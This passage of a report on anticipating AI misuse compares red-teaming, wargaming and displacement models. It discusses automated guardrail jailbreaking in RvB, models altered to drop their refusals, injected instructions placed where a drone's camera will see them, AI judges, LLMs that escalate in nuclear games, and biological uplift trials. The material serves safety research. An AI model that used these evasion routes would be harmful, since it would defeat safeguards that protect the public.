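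In its reply to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) said that its intelligence analysts had considered the terrorists' aims and reasoning before giving their probabilities, so the numbers already reflected an intelligent adversary. It also said that one member of the committee had accepted that this was possible. The argument is reasonable for the defences that existed in 2006. It works less well for a defence that the government is only considering, because the analysts would have to estimate the probabilities again for each proposal.

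DHS's other objection is stronger and applies directly to the displacement model. Models with a maximising attacker assume that terrorists know which option does the most harm. DHS doubted this because even the government's own experts could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. Attackers choose based on the harm they expect, and DHS had no data on that. The largest L_i is therefore a worst case, since attackers who misjudge their options may move to a route that hardly works. Fraudsters probably make this mistake less often than bioterrorists do, because they can try a new method and see within days how much money it makes.

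*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) responds to a later defence of DHS's approach. It argues that because attackers do research, an estimate based on what the defender knows today can be wrong even if the experts are perfectly calibrated. In its example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so the defender is tempted to protect heavily against B and leave A undefended.

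Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker uses A, which works 30% of the time. Protecting only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000). Protecting against both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). If the attacker can check both attacks in advance, there is a 28% chance that neither will work and the attacker will not attack. People who misuse AI can easily do this kind of research, because testing a safeguard usually takes one prompt.

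Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who can't know the attacker's probabilities should list the plausible ones and choose the defence with the least bad worst case. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes another compromise, adversarial risk analysis, which combines game theory with risk analysis but doesn't assume that attacker and defender each know what the other knows. The two sides in the debate never settled whether fixed probabilities were useless or merely incomplete, but DHS acknowledged that it needed to model intelligent adversaries better and said it would adopt all the committee's credible and actionable recommendations in later assessments.

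### Where displaced misusers of AI could go

The closest substitutes for a well-protected model are other companies' less protected models and open-weight models. In an October 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper predicts that a very large act of AI-enabled terrorism would probably involve one of these substitutes. Casper co-authored a Harvard paper on how such an attack might happen.

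Some of his figures help estimate the cost of switching. Retraining an open-weight model to remove its safeguards or sharpen a harmful ability costs a few thousand dollars at most. Many users don't need to pay for this, because a search of Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models, returns about 15,000 models already altered so that they shouldn't refuse harmful requests. Many of these must be too weak to help with anything difficult, so the number is better evidence of how easy it is to avoid refusals than of how much harm would follow.

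Casper also estimates that open models stay about six months behind the best closed ones. If he is right, the displacement model implies that a safeguard on the leading model does the most good during those months, because attackers who need that model's abilities have no equal substitute yet. Scammers who need fluent messages probably had a substitute long ago. The same safeguard could therefore prevent most misuse that depends on the leading model but only move scams to other models.

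None of this measures displacement. Casper offers an expert's forecast and evidence that substitutes exist, and the threat reports describe a few people who switched after a refusal. Measuring displacement would require data like Enders and Sandler's, with misuse of many models counted the same way before and after one of them became harder to misuse. The most important part of that data would be missing, because nobody counts the misuse of downloaded models.

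### Repeating the attack after each repair

Red-teamers can answer the criticism that their tests assume the defender never adapts by testing in rounds. They attack, let the developer repair the weakness, and attack again until new attacks become rare or difficult. They can then see how the attacker's methods change and whether each one works, instead of relying on a wargame umpire's opinion about what would have worked.

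Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, automated this process in *RvB* (short for "Red Team vs. Blue Team"). They tried it on two tasks in which one AI agent attacked and another made repairs.

The first task used a pharmacy management web application that ran on an isolated system and contained ten selected vulnerabilities. In each of five rounds, the attacking agent looked for a way in and reported what it found, and the defending agent then changed the application's code. A defence counted as successful only if a check found that the attack now failed and the application still worked. The defence success rate reached 80% in the third round and 90% in the fifth.

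The check on the service was important. In a comparison group, where the agents cooperated instead of opposing each other, the attack failed in up to 60% of cases only because the repair had broken the application. This never happened under RvB. Huang and colleagues credit the attacker's precise reports, which showed the defender what to fix.

They also say the attacker improved, because the number of successful attacks it had found rose from five to seven. This is weak evidence. The figure is a running total, so it can't fall, and an attacker that never improved might also find two more attacks given four more rounds.

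In the second task, the attacker rewrote harmful requests to get them past a guardrail (a filter around a language model), and the defender added rules after each successful attack. Over four rounds, the share of attacks that the guardrail stopped rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of turns the attacker needed for each breach rose from 1.50 to 11.09. The guardrail rarely blocked harmless requests, and later versions also did better against the attacks from earlier rounds.

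More than half of the attacks still succeeded in the last round, so the guardrail was still a poor safeguard despite considerable improvement. The experiment also shows how misleading a fixed set of prompts can be. On one public set of jailbreak tests, the initial guardrail already scored 96% and the final one 99%. A developer who relied on that test would have seen almost no room for improvement in a filter that stopped none of the live attacker's first attempts. The two tests used different requests, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

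### What the rounds leave out

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited set of web vulnerabilities and that real attackers and defenders don't take turns. They also reset both agents between rounds, so the attacker met each repaired system without remembering the previous one, and its tools and abilities stayed the same throughout. A criminal group would remember earlier rounds and might buy a better tool. Developers could extend the test by letting the attacker keep its memory and gain new tools between rounds.

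Running more rounds would not give the test attacker the alternatives a real one has. The attacker in the guardrail task spent 11 turns on a breach because it had nothing else to do. A real scammer might have switched to another company's chatbot after three turns, kept the same chatbot but chosen victims whom an innocent-looking message would fool, or given up altogether.

These omissions bias the result in opposite directions. If attackers move to another provider or target, the loop overstates how much harm the repairs prevent. If they give up, it understates the benefit, because it counts a breach on the eleventh turn that a real attacker would never have reached. The figure of 11.09 turns is still useful as a measure of how much more effort the route now takes, but the loop can't show how much effort would make attackers quit or go elsewhere.

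How much displacement matters depends on the attackers' next-best route. If the gangs' best alternative in the invented example were worth only 0.3 instead of 2.5, harm would fall by 90% even if every gang moved, compared with 93% if they all stayed, and a developer could safely ignore displacement. Repeated red-teaming is therefore most informative about abilities that only one well-protected model has, and least informative about ordinary fraud, for which any of a dozen models would suffice.

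## How far a wargame's outcome can be trusted

A wargame can include moves that attack-and-repair rounds leave out, but an adjudicator has to judge whether each move works because there is no real chatbot or bank to test it on. The players also have to behave roughly as real attackers and defenders would. If the adjudicator misjudges a move or the players behave unrealistically, the game can produce a detailed and convincing story about events that would never happen. Researchers have measured some of these errors, but mostly in games about subjects other than AI misuse.

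### Rules or judgement

Wargamers classify adjudication by how much freedom the umpire has. Under rigid adjudication, predetermined rules and data settle each result. Under free adjudication, the umpire decides from professional judgement and experience. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the result the rules give but may change or overrule it.

Suppose a banned gang tries to open a new account. A rigid rule might give it a 70% chance of success. This treats every gang alike, but the designer needs a basis for the 70%, and the rule doesn't cover moves the designer didn't consider. A free umpire can handle an unexpected move, but another umpire might rule differently, and so might the same umpire on another day.

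In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much the method matters when the umpire is an AI model. He used nine games of an exercise about a break-in in July 2026, when AI agents taking an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face's servers. The exercise is about what investigators could prove afterwards, so it relates only loosely to misuse. Seven roles, including the AI lab, the investigators and a regulator, submitted a total of 378 actions, all from a fixed script.

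Each action came with a claimed chance of success and arguments for and against it. The adjudicator turned these into a target for a 20-sided die. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls the same and changed only the adjudicator, so any difference in outcome had to come from the rulings. In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

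Epstein then had two AI judges, Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5, rule on the same actions again.

| Method | Who sets the target | Outcomes changed when Opus 5 ruled again | Outcomes changed when Gemini ruled again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook | No AI judge | No AI judge |
| Semi-rigid | The rulebook, with adjustments by the judge | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Free | The judge | 15.9% | 13.5% |

Six weeks passed between the runs, so some of the changes may come from updates to the models. As expected, a judge with a rulebook to start from varies less. Suppose the story of a game depends on ten rulings, each equally likely to change. With Opus 5 as a semi-rigid judge, all ten would come out the same the second time in about 75% of games, compared with about 18% with Opus 5 as a free judge. This calculation treats the rulings as independent and ignores that players in a live game would make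 different moves after the first changed result.

Replacing one AI judge with the other changed the outcome only about three percentage points more often than rerunning the same judge, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. But under the semi-rigid method, which let judges depart from the rulebook's target, Gemini kept that target in 93% of its rulings and Opus 5 in only 16%, although both had the same instructions. Readers therefore learn little about how closely an AI judge followed the rules if the organiser reports only that it applied them.

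### Errors that cancel out in the total

Epstein also tried a panel of four AI judges from different companies and used the median of their estimates. The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279. Comparing success rates to check the panel for bias would therefore have shown almost no difference.

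Disagreement among the judges also did not predict when the panel would depart from the rulebook. The panel did so about as often when the judges nearly agreed as when they were far apart. Each judge could answer that it was not sure, but none did in 1,511 individual rulings.

Whether these changes affect a game's conclusions depends largely on how many rulings each conclusion rests on. In all nine of Epstein's games, the actors adopted a condition on releasing future AI agents. This finding rested on 190 rulings. It held in every adjudicator's first run, and only one repeat run removed it from a single game. Epstein also found that the next generation of agents took up its predecessors' work, but this finding rested on only 15 rulings. It appeared in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the number changed every time a judge ruled again.

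The main finding of a misuse game could easily be fragile. For example, if a gang moves to an open-weight model after a ban, the whole episode may depend on one ruling about whether the gang could get the model to work. Organisers can count such rulings in their records, and they could rerun the game from the few that matter most.

The study measures whether rulings are consistent, but doesn't test whether they are correct. Epstein's rulebook is perfectly consistent, but it bases each ruling on the player's own claim. A player who claims a 90% chance of success gets a target of 3 and one who claims 40% gets a target of 13, whether or not either claim is reasonable. Epstein plans to have two human wargamers judge 40 of the actions without seeing the AI rulings, which would be the first check on which rulings were right. He declares a commercial interest because he founded the Long Game Project,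 the consultancy that made the exercise, and it could profit from wider use of these methods. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

### AI graders in red-teaming

Red teams have a similar problem when an AI model decides whether an attack succeeded. Epstein thinks the usual method, in which a model reads a set of criteria and chooses a score, is closest to free adjudication. If he is right, grading the same attacks again might change many of the results. He has not tested this, and grading an existing answer may be easier than deciding what a fictional regulator could achieve.

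Earlier studies that Epstein reviews found that AI judges tend to favour long answers and answers they wrote themselves. A red-team grader that favours long answers could count a long but useless one as a successful jailbreak. In Epstein's pilot, one AI judge twice declined to rule on an action that touched on biological risk, then ruled on the third attempt. A grader that often declined in this way would be least reliable on the answers a biology red team most needs to assess.

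Random grading errors also inflate the measured success rate when nearly every attack fails. In Epstein's games, about 72% of actions succeeded, so errors in one direction could offset errors in the other. Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts, of which 10 really succeed, and the grader gets a random 3% of results wrong. The grader will report about 300 failures as successes and will probably miss none of the real successes, so the reported success rate will be about 3.1% instead of 0.1%. People can correct most of this by checking only the 310 or so attempts that the grader marked as successes.

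Red teams can also sometimes replace a grader's opinion with a test, for example by running a piece of attack software. A wargame umpire has no comparable way to check a ruling that a bank would have frozen a payment within two days.

### How well an AI model plays an adversary

Even with sound rulings, a wargame is not much use if its attacker behaves unlike any real one. Human players are expensive, and their play varies with their background and even their mood, so organisers increasingly have an AI model play the adversary. The National Security Institute (NSI) tested this in November 2025 with its Arctic game, in which 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced an AI playing Russia. The model was an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT, some way behind the newest, working from written instructions on Russian priorities and institutions.

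In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform under naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged film footage that made the boarding look like aggression. Some attachés wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument. NSI considers specific dilemmas like this the AI's main success. They are a good sign, since vague threats would have been easier to write and less useful to the players.

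The AI did worse on factual details and on Russia's character. It based a "safety zone" on a maritime convention that doesn't provide for one, as the Latvian attaché pointed out during play. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland doesn't buy. It played Russia as calm and methodical and never made a nuclear threat, whereas the Russia experts who reviewed the game expected more bluster and more sudden risks. Its operations also ran without the delays, poor communication and corruption that hamper real ones.

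Some of these faults probably came from the instructions, which penalised escalation and left out Russian military intelligence. Others may have disappeared in later models. But participants also thought that the AI sometimes applied pressure regardless of what NATO had done, as if it had decided its moves in advance, and this criticism matters a great deal for adaptive misuse. The AI was instructed to adjust the weight it gave to different Russian ministries in response to events, but only in small steps that made little difference. A live opponent that doesn't react is hardly better than a script and more misleading, because the organisers will believe they have seen adaptation.

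Nobody played Russia in a parallel game for comparison. The verdict rests on the opinions of the attachés and four outside experts, who could judge whether a move looked Russian but not whether Russia would have made it. In a misuse game, similar faults would probably produce a gang that never loses a password, argues over money or misunderstands its own software. That gang would get past a safeguard faster than most real gangs.

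### Why AI players escalate

A dispute over nuclear games shows how hard it can be to explain an AI player's behaviour. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and in 329 turns no model chose any of the eight actions that were concessions. The mildest choice any model made was to return to its starting position, which accounted for about 7% of all choices.

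*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes this mainly to the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors explain how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while the doubts officials express in private never reach the training data. The paper presents this explanation as plausible but untested.

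The reply in War on the Rocks gives the game more weight, based on the three small tests described earlier. Those tests are suggestive, but they can't show whether Payne's goals or his menu made the difference.

Payne's results give some support to both explanations. In one scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. The rules and the scenario were the same, so the difference must come mostly from the models. But GPT-5.2 played very differently when the game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline, and the median of its highest escalation in each game rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features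 of those scenarios may have contributed.

The assigned role mattered in at least one game, where Claude justified a strategic nuclear threat by citing its role as aggressor and an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. The menu of actions is a less convincing explanation for the lack of concessions, since concessions made up more than a quarter of it. However, listing nuclear strikes on every turn may make them seem more normal.

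Payne's scoring rule probably also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. The models saw the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that restraint lost territory. GPT-5.2 twice ended in all-out nuclear war, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action and a random "accident" rule raised it to the maximum.

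A misuse game could go wrong in the same ways. An AI player that never concedes will never abandon fraud, so it will make displacement look more common than it is. The designers could check for such errors by running the game with several models, varying how the goals are worded and whether players pick moves from a menu or write their own. If the gang moves to an open-weight model under only one wording, the wording caused that result.

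Repeating the game with one model doesn't make the outcome much more trustworthy. War on the Rocks compares it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Groups of people differ, so running a game with many groups averages out some of their peculiarities, but every copy of a model has the same ones. An outside comparison is more informative. Payne cites a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that gave the same US-China crisis to national security experts and language models. The models were significantly more aggressive and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents.

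Panda and Reddie conclude that a game between language models provides data on language models but little evidence of how people would behave. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, help umpires and analyse notes. This seems right for nuclear crises, where people still make the decisions. It is less clear for cyber misuse, because some attackers already leave many of their decisions to AI agents. A model is a close stand-in for an agent that rebuilds malware after each detection, but a much weaker one for the person who decides whether to carry on after a ban.

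### Forecasting decisions in real conflicts

In 1999 the New Zealand government was splitting up its state electricity generator, and a private competitor, Contact Energy, wanted to know how the new companies would behave. Its executives played the rival managers in a series of trading simulations. The results differed so much from what the executives expected that they ignored them. The company learned "to our cost", according to one of its managers, that the role-play had correctly predicted what happened.

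*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) provides stronger evidence than one manager's recollection. Green tested the idea on six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a strike threat by American football players, a nurses' pay dispute and an argument within British Steel over whether to buy new plants. Each player received one role and a description of the situation. The players then met and acted out the conflict, usually for up to an hour, until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Most were students with no special knowledge of the subject.

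After the role-play, the players matched their decision to the closest one on a short list that included what had actually happened. Other participants, also mostly students, read the same material and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also sent the material to experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and 21 of them made forecasts. All three groups chose from the same lists, so Green could compare the groups' accuracy with each other and with random guessing. Four of the six sets of role-play results came from earlier research by J. Scott Armstrong.

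The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision.

| Conflict | Random guess | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| A manufacturer proposes a joint distribution scheme | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| Football players and team owners dispute revenue | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company considers new plants | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
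| Drug company's board considers a harmful product | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses and management dispute pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Some game theorists might reasonably have objected to the choice of conflicts. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) therefore added three of the types they preferred, including an international confrontation and a takeover battle in telecommunications. Together with five of the original six, this made eight conflicts. Across these eight, 62% of 105 role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 31% of 102 forecasts by game theorists and 32% of 357 by students using their own judgement.

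This large advantage came from inexperienced players who had an hour or less to spend. The likely reason is that role-players see how the other parties react, while someone thinking about the conflict alone has to imagine every reaction. For example, someone playing a gang member might expect the bank to ignore a warning, but would find out at once that the person playing the bank doesn't.

Accuracy varied a good deal around the average. In the artists' dispute, only 29% of the role-plays matched the real decision, in which the government gave in, although nearly all the rest came close. An organiser who ran a game only once would have been wrong more than a third of the time on average. A repeated game can still be useful when its most common result is wrong. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, describes a negotiation over a journal's royalties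 in which unaided judges saw a 12% chance that the parties would cancel their contract. The parties cancelled in 42% of the role-plays, and they also cancelled in reality. The most common role-play result was wrong, but the role-plays would have given a much better warning than the judges' estimate.

### Objections to the forecasting studies

The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A peculiarity in how Green described the nurses' dispute, for example, could affect all 22 of his role-plays of it. The number of conflicts, eight, is therefore a better measure of the study's size than the number of role-plays, 105. Armstrong calculated that if role-play and game theory were equally accurate, results as lopsided as those for the first six conflicts would appear only 3% of the time. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but those six conflicts may still not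 be representative of conflicts in general.

The researchers also chose the cases and may have preferred surprising ones, which would put unaided judgement at a disadvantage. Armstrong checked this by comparing the conflicts that unaided judges found easy with those they found hard. Role-play cut errors by about half in both groups, which is fairly reassuring. He argues that some features of the design even favoured the game theorists, who volunteered, had as much time as they wanted and knew that Green would publish their names.

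Armstrong was not a neutral judge, since much of the role-play data was his and he had arranged for the journal to accept the paper. He admitted that the experiments were run by researchers who expected role-play to do better, and he asked for someone who believed in game theory to repeat them. Green's follow-up answered the complaint about the choice of conflicts, but it was not an independent replication.

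Green's results are also limited because the list of possible decisions always contained the real one, and random guessing was right about a quarter of the time. The experiments show that role-players can often tell which of several known outcomes will follow, but they didn't measure whether players would come up with the right one themselves. Anticipating misuse often means thinking of a move that nobody has listed, like the biology platform's rerouting.

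His role-plays also had no umpire. If the players representing the nurses and the managers agreed on a pay rise, that was the outcome, and nobody had to decide whether it would have worked. In a game about fraud, an umpire must rule on whether a message deceives its victim or a new account survives detection, so the errors that Epstein measured add to any errors by the players. Accuracy may therefore be lower than the 62% found in the role-plays.

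A more basic objection is that a criminal gang and an AI developer don't negotiate. Most of the conflicts Green studied involved a few people who knew each other and had to reach a decision together. A developer may know a scammer only as an account number, and the scammer may be one of thousands who never speak to anyone at the company. If role-play's advantage comes from personal interaction, it is less useful for predicting this kind of conflict.

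The drug company's case is the closest to this situation, because the board was deciding what to do about customers who were not in the room. It is also the only one of the six in which game theorists beat the role-players, by 84% to 76%. Green suggests this may be because, as the economist Herbert Gintis argued, people behave more like the self-interested calculators of economic theory when they deal with anonymous others. If so, a calculation like the displacement model might predict where a profit-seeking gang goes at least as well as a wargame would, though one case can't establish this. Armstrong left the drug company's case out when he recalculated the averages, because it didn't involve conflicting parties. Role-play then averaged 61%, and game theory averaged 28%, which is no better than a random guess. Leaving the case out is fair when assessing role-play between opponents, but it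 removes the case that most resembles much of AI misuse.

### Checking AI wargames against real events

The published accounts of the AI exercises described so far include no score like Green's. Payne's countries are fictional, and Epstein's games had no correct answers. NSI accepts that checking an AI adversary's accuracy is "inherently difficult".

Some comparisons between wargames and real events are now possible. RAND first ran Robot Insurgency in spring 2025 and set it 12 to 18 months ahead, and the attack on Hugging Face came within that period. The game did not forecast the attack, because the rogue agents were part of its script. A game adds its players' decisions to the scenario, so a fair score would compare those decisions with what officials and companies did after the real attack.

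Developers could repeat Green's experiment with their own records of misuse. They could describe a real user's position just before a ban, disguise the names and details, and give the roles to people who don't know the case. The players would make free-form moves before matching them to a list of possible responses, so the test would also show how often they thought of the real response without help. An AI player would need cases from after its training, because its training data may include the published threat reports.

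This test would still have a bias that Green's didn't. He knew how all of his conflicts ended, but nearly all the bans whose outcome is known would involve attackers who came back. A game in which attackers never give up would score well on those cases even if most banned users quit.

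## Which failures each method finds

The most direct way to compare red-teaming with wargaming would be to have separate teams apply each method to the same frontier AI deployment and compare the failures they find, but nobody appears to have published such a study. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed as an open question how to extend red-teaming, or related practices such as tabletop exercises, to AI problems in the physical and political world. Eight years later, the evidence on which failures each method finds still comes mostly from related fields.

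*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot that put seven applications from five organisations through model testing, red-teaming and field testing, but not a wargame. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares manual and automated attacks on the same challenges. Automated attacks succeeded more often on most challenges, especially those that rewarded systematic search, while people sometimes did better on challenges that needed a creative idea. If two kinds of red-teaming have different strengths, the strengths of red-teaming and wargaming probably differ more, but this is a guess.

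### An exercise on a drone swarm

The closest evidence comes from an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University, which Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) describe in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*. A Blue team defended a drone surveillance system on paper, and a Red team planned attacks on it. The system uses a swarm of drones to guard the perimeter of a military base. A single operator tells an AI agent what the swarm should do, the agent issues the commands, and a computer vision model looks for intruders.

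Blue used STPA-Sec, a method that works backwards from harm. The team lists the losses it must prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a drone flying too close to an aircraft. Next, it looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands (or missing commands) that would create a hazard. It then works out which attacks could cause those actions and chooses mitigations, preferring ones that work against several attacks.

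Red followed similar steps from the attacker's side, with incomplete knowledge of the system. It sketched the functions any such swarm would need, such as planning a route, avoiding obstacles and reporting what it sees, and looked for attacks that would work on many possible designs. Blue's system had every function Red guessed.

The two teams listed the same four losses in different orders. Blue put death or injury first and the loss of sensitive information last, while Red put sensitive information first. Blue also missed a hazard that Red identified, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

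Red devised 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of the 21. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed.

These totals don't show how many of the 11 unanticipated attacks worked. Of all 21 attacks, 10 succeeded at least partly, so about five of the 11 would have done so if Blue's foresight made no difference. Thinking of an attack in advance was a good defence if nearly all 10 successes came from attacks that Blue had missed. The number matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for such an exercise, because a longer list of possible attacks is useful only if it leads to better defences.

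Walsh and colleagues explain three of the attacks in detail. All three try to stop the swarm from raising an alert about an intruder.

- Intruders disguise themselves as friendly forces. Blue identifies its own people with AprilTags, printed markers that a camera can read, so the attack fails.
- Intruders wear an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to make a vision model misclassify what it sees. Blue had considered training the model against such patches and processing the images first. The players could not tell whether this would work and concluded that the question needed practical red-teaming.
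- Intruders create ambiguous signals elsewhere. The drone automatically leaves its planned route to investigate them, which draws it away from the real threat. Blue had no mitigation, and the attack succeeds.

The patch and the decoy show what each method might miss. Discussion can't settle whether a particular patch fools a particular model, but a red team with a camera could find out. The decoy works even if the vision model makes no mistakes, because the weakness is in the rule that sends the drone to investigate. A red team told to attack only the vision model would have no reason to look for that weakness.

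Most of Red's attacks targeted the wider system. About five of the listed attacks aim mainly at an AI model, for example by placing a malicious instruction where a drone will see it. Others jam radio signals, drain a battery or flood the operator with alerts. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec directs red teams towards the whole system, not just the generative AI component. This is plausible, but they had no second Red team working without STPA-Sec, so the breadth may have come from the team members rather than the method.

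The exercise is weak evidence in other ways too. It took place once and on paper, so attacks counted as "successful" only because someone judged that they would work. The slides list 20 attacks instead of 21, perhaps because they omit the irrelevant one. No separate red team attacked a working swarm, so we can't tell what such a team would have found or missed. The exercise is also barely a wargame under the definition used here, because Red planned around the defences Blue had chosen and Blue had no reported turn to respond. Red's goal also differed from a misuser's, because Red was attacking an AI system and a misuser wants the system to work.

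### RAND's study of biological-attack planning

An older study combined parts of both methods on a subject closer to misuse. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether language models available in summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack. They called it a red-team study, although the participants' main task was not to break a safeguard. Teams of three played malicious groups with a stated aim and limited resources, as they might in a wargame, and each wrote a plan.

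In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet plus one of two language models, called A and B. The 12 teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person.

Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), each for feasibility in their own field. They first scored alone, then met for two days. For each plan, the experts with the lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, and everyone scored again. The researchers combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3 instead of the 5 that an ordinary average would give, which makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

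Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), so the study found no evidence that the models helped. None of the plans was satisfactory.

But twelve teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their teams may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, which could have hidden a benefit.

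A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to a model. In one scenario, RAND added two teams with little experience of biology or language models, which scored 2.12 and 1.25. It also added a team skilled at jailbreaking, which scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. That score is probably too high, because only four experts judged the plan and they skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The chat logs and interviews also indicated that jailbreaking had not helped the team much and that its biology score came mainly from careful reading, which a test that counted successful jailbreaks would not have shown.

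RAND's study also showed what people did after a refusal. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. The study could show this small-scale displacement only because its design let participants use sources other than the model.

However, the rules barred most other options. Teams could not switch to another language model, use the dark web or read sources in other languages. Nobody played the police or the model's developer, so no plan had to survive a defender's response. The study therefore tested how useful a model was to a planner with one obvious substitute, but not how a planner adapts to an opponent.

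### Later tests of biological help

RAND's result is out of date as a judgement about current AI. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that three models from 2024 do increase the risk, based on dialogues in which the models gave accurate instructions. Dialogues alone can't show how much better a person does with a model than without one, so they complement the earlier experiment but don't replace it.

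*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. The tasks were done on computers and were not complete attack plans, so the result doesn't directly contradict RAND's. But it does make a new null result from the same tasks look unlikely.

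The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. This is a problem for human red teams as well as for uplift studies, because testers who don't know how to use a model well will understate what a more skilful attacker could do with it.

Other designs remove some of RAND's weaknesses. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with or without language models. The models ran without safety classifiers, and participants could switch freely between three companies' products. This design comes closer than RAND's to measuring what models can contribute, because the models in RAND's study refused some requests.

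*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead tests whether Beam would give an attacker more help than they could already get elsewhere, a comparison that is useful for thinking about displacement. Ten novices planned with a pre-release version of Beam and ten with Kimi K3, an existing model. Kimi K3's users averaged 6.6 and Beam's averaged 0.4, with one significant outlier. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material help.

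That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines material uplift as an increase over what an adversary could achieve with other public resources, such as an internet search. All 20 participants in the Beam trial had a model, so there was no group limited to those other resources for comparison. The trial does give weak evidence that Beam is no more useful to such an attacker than Kimi K3, but it had only 20 participants and one extreme score.

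### Two methods in one clinic

Health care has better evidence on how two methods compare when applied to the same system. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) studied a London service that manages patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. On one day, two groups of five staff, matched by profession, looked for things that could go wrong.

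One group used SWIFT, a form of structured brainstorming in which facilitators ask "what if?" at each step of the work. The other used HFMEA, in which participants list the ways each step could fail and rate how likely and severe each failure is. Both groups started from the same map of the clinic's tasks. SWIFT took two hours and HFMEA took six.

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
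| Full match in the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |

The match counts differ slightly because one group sometimes split a risk that the other treated as one. Even among the 12 risks that the HFMEA group rated most serious and wanted to analyse further, none had a full match in the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all.

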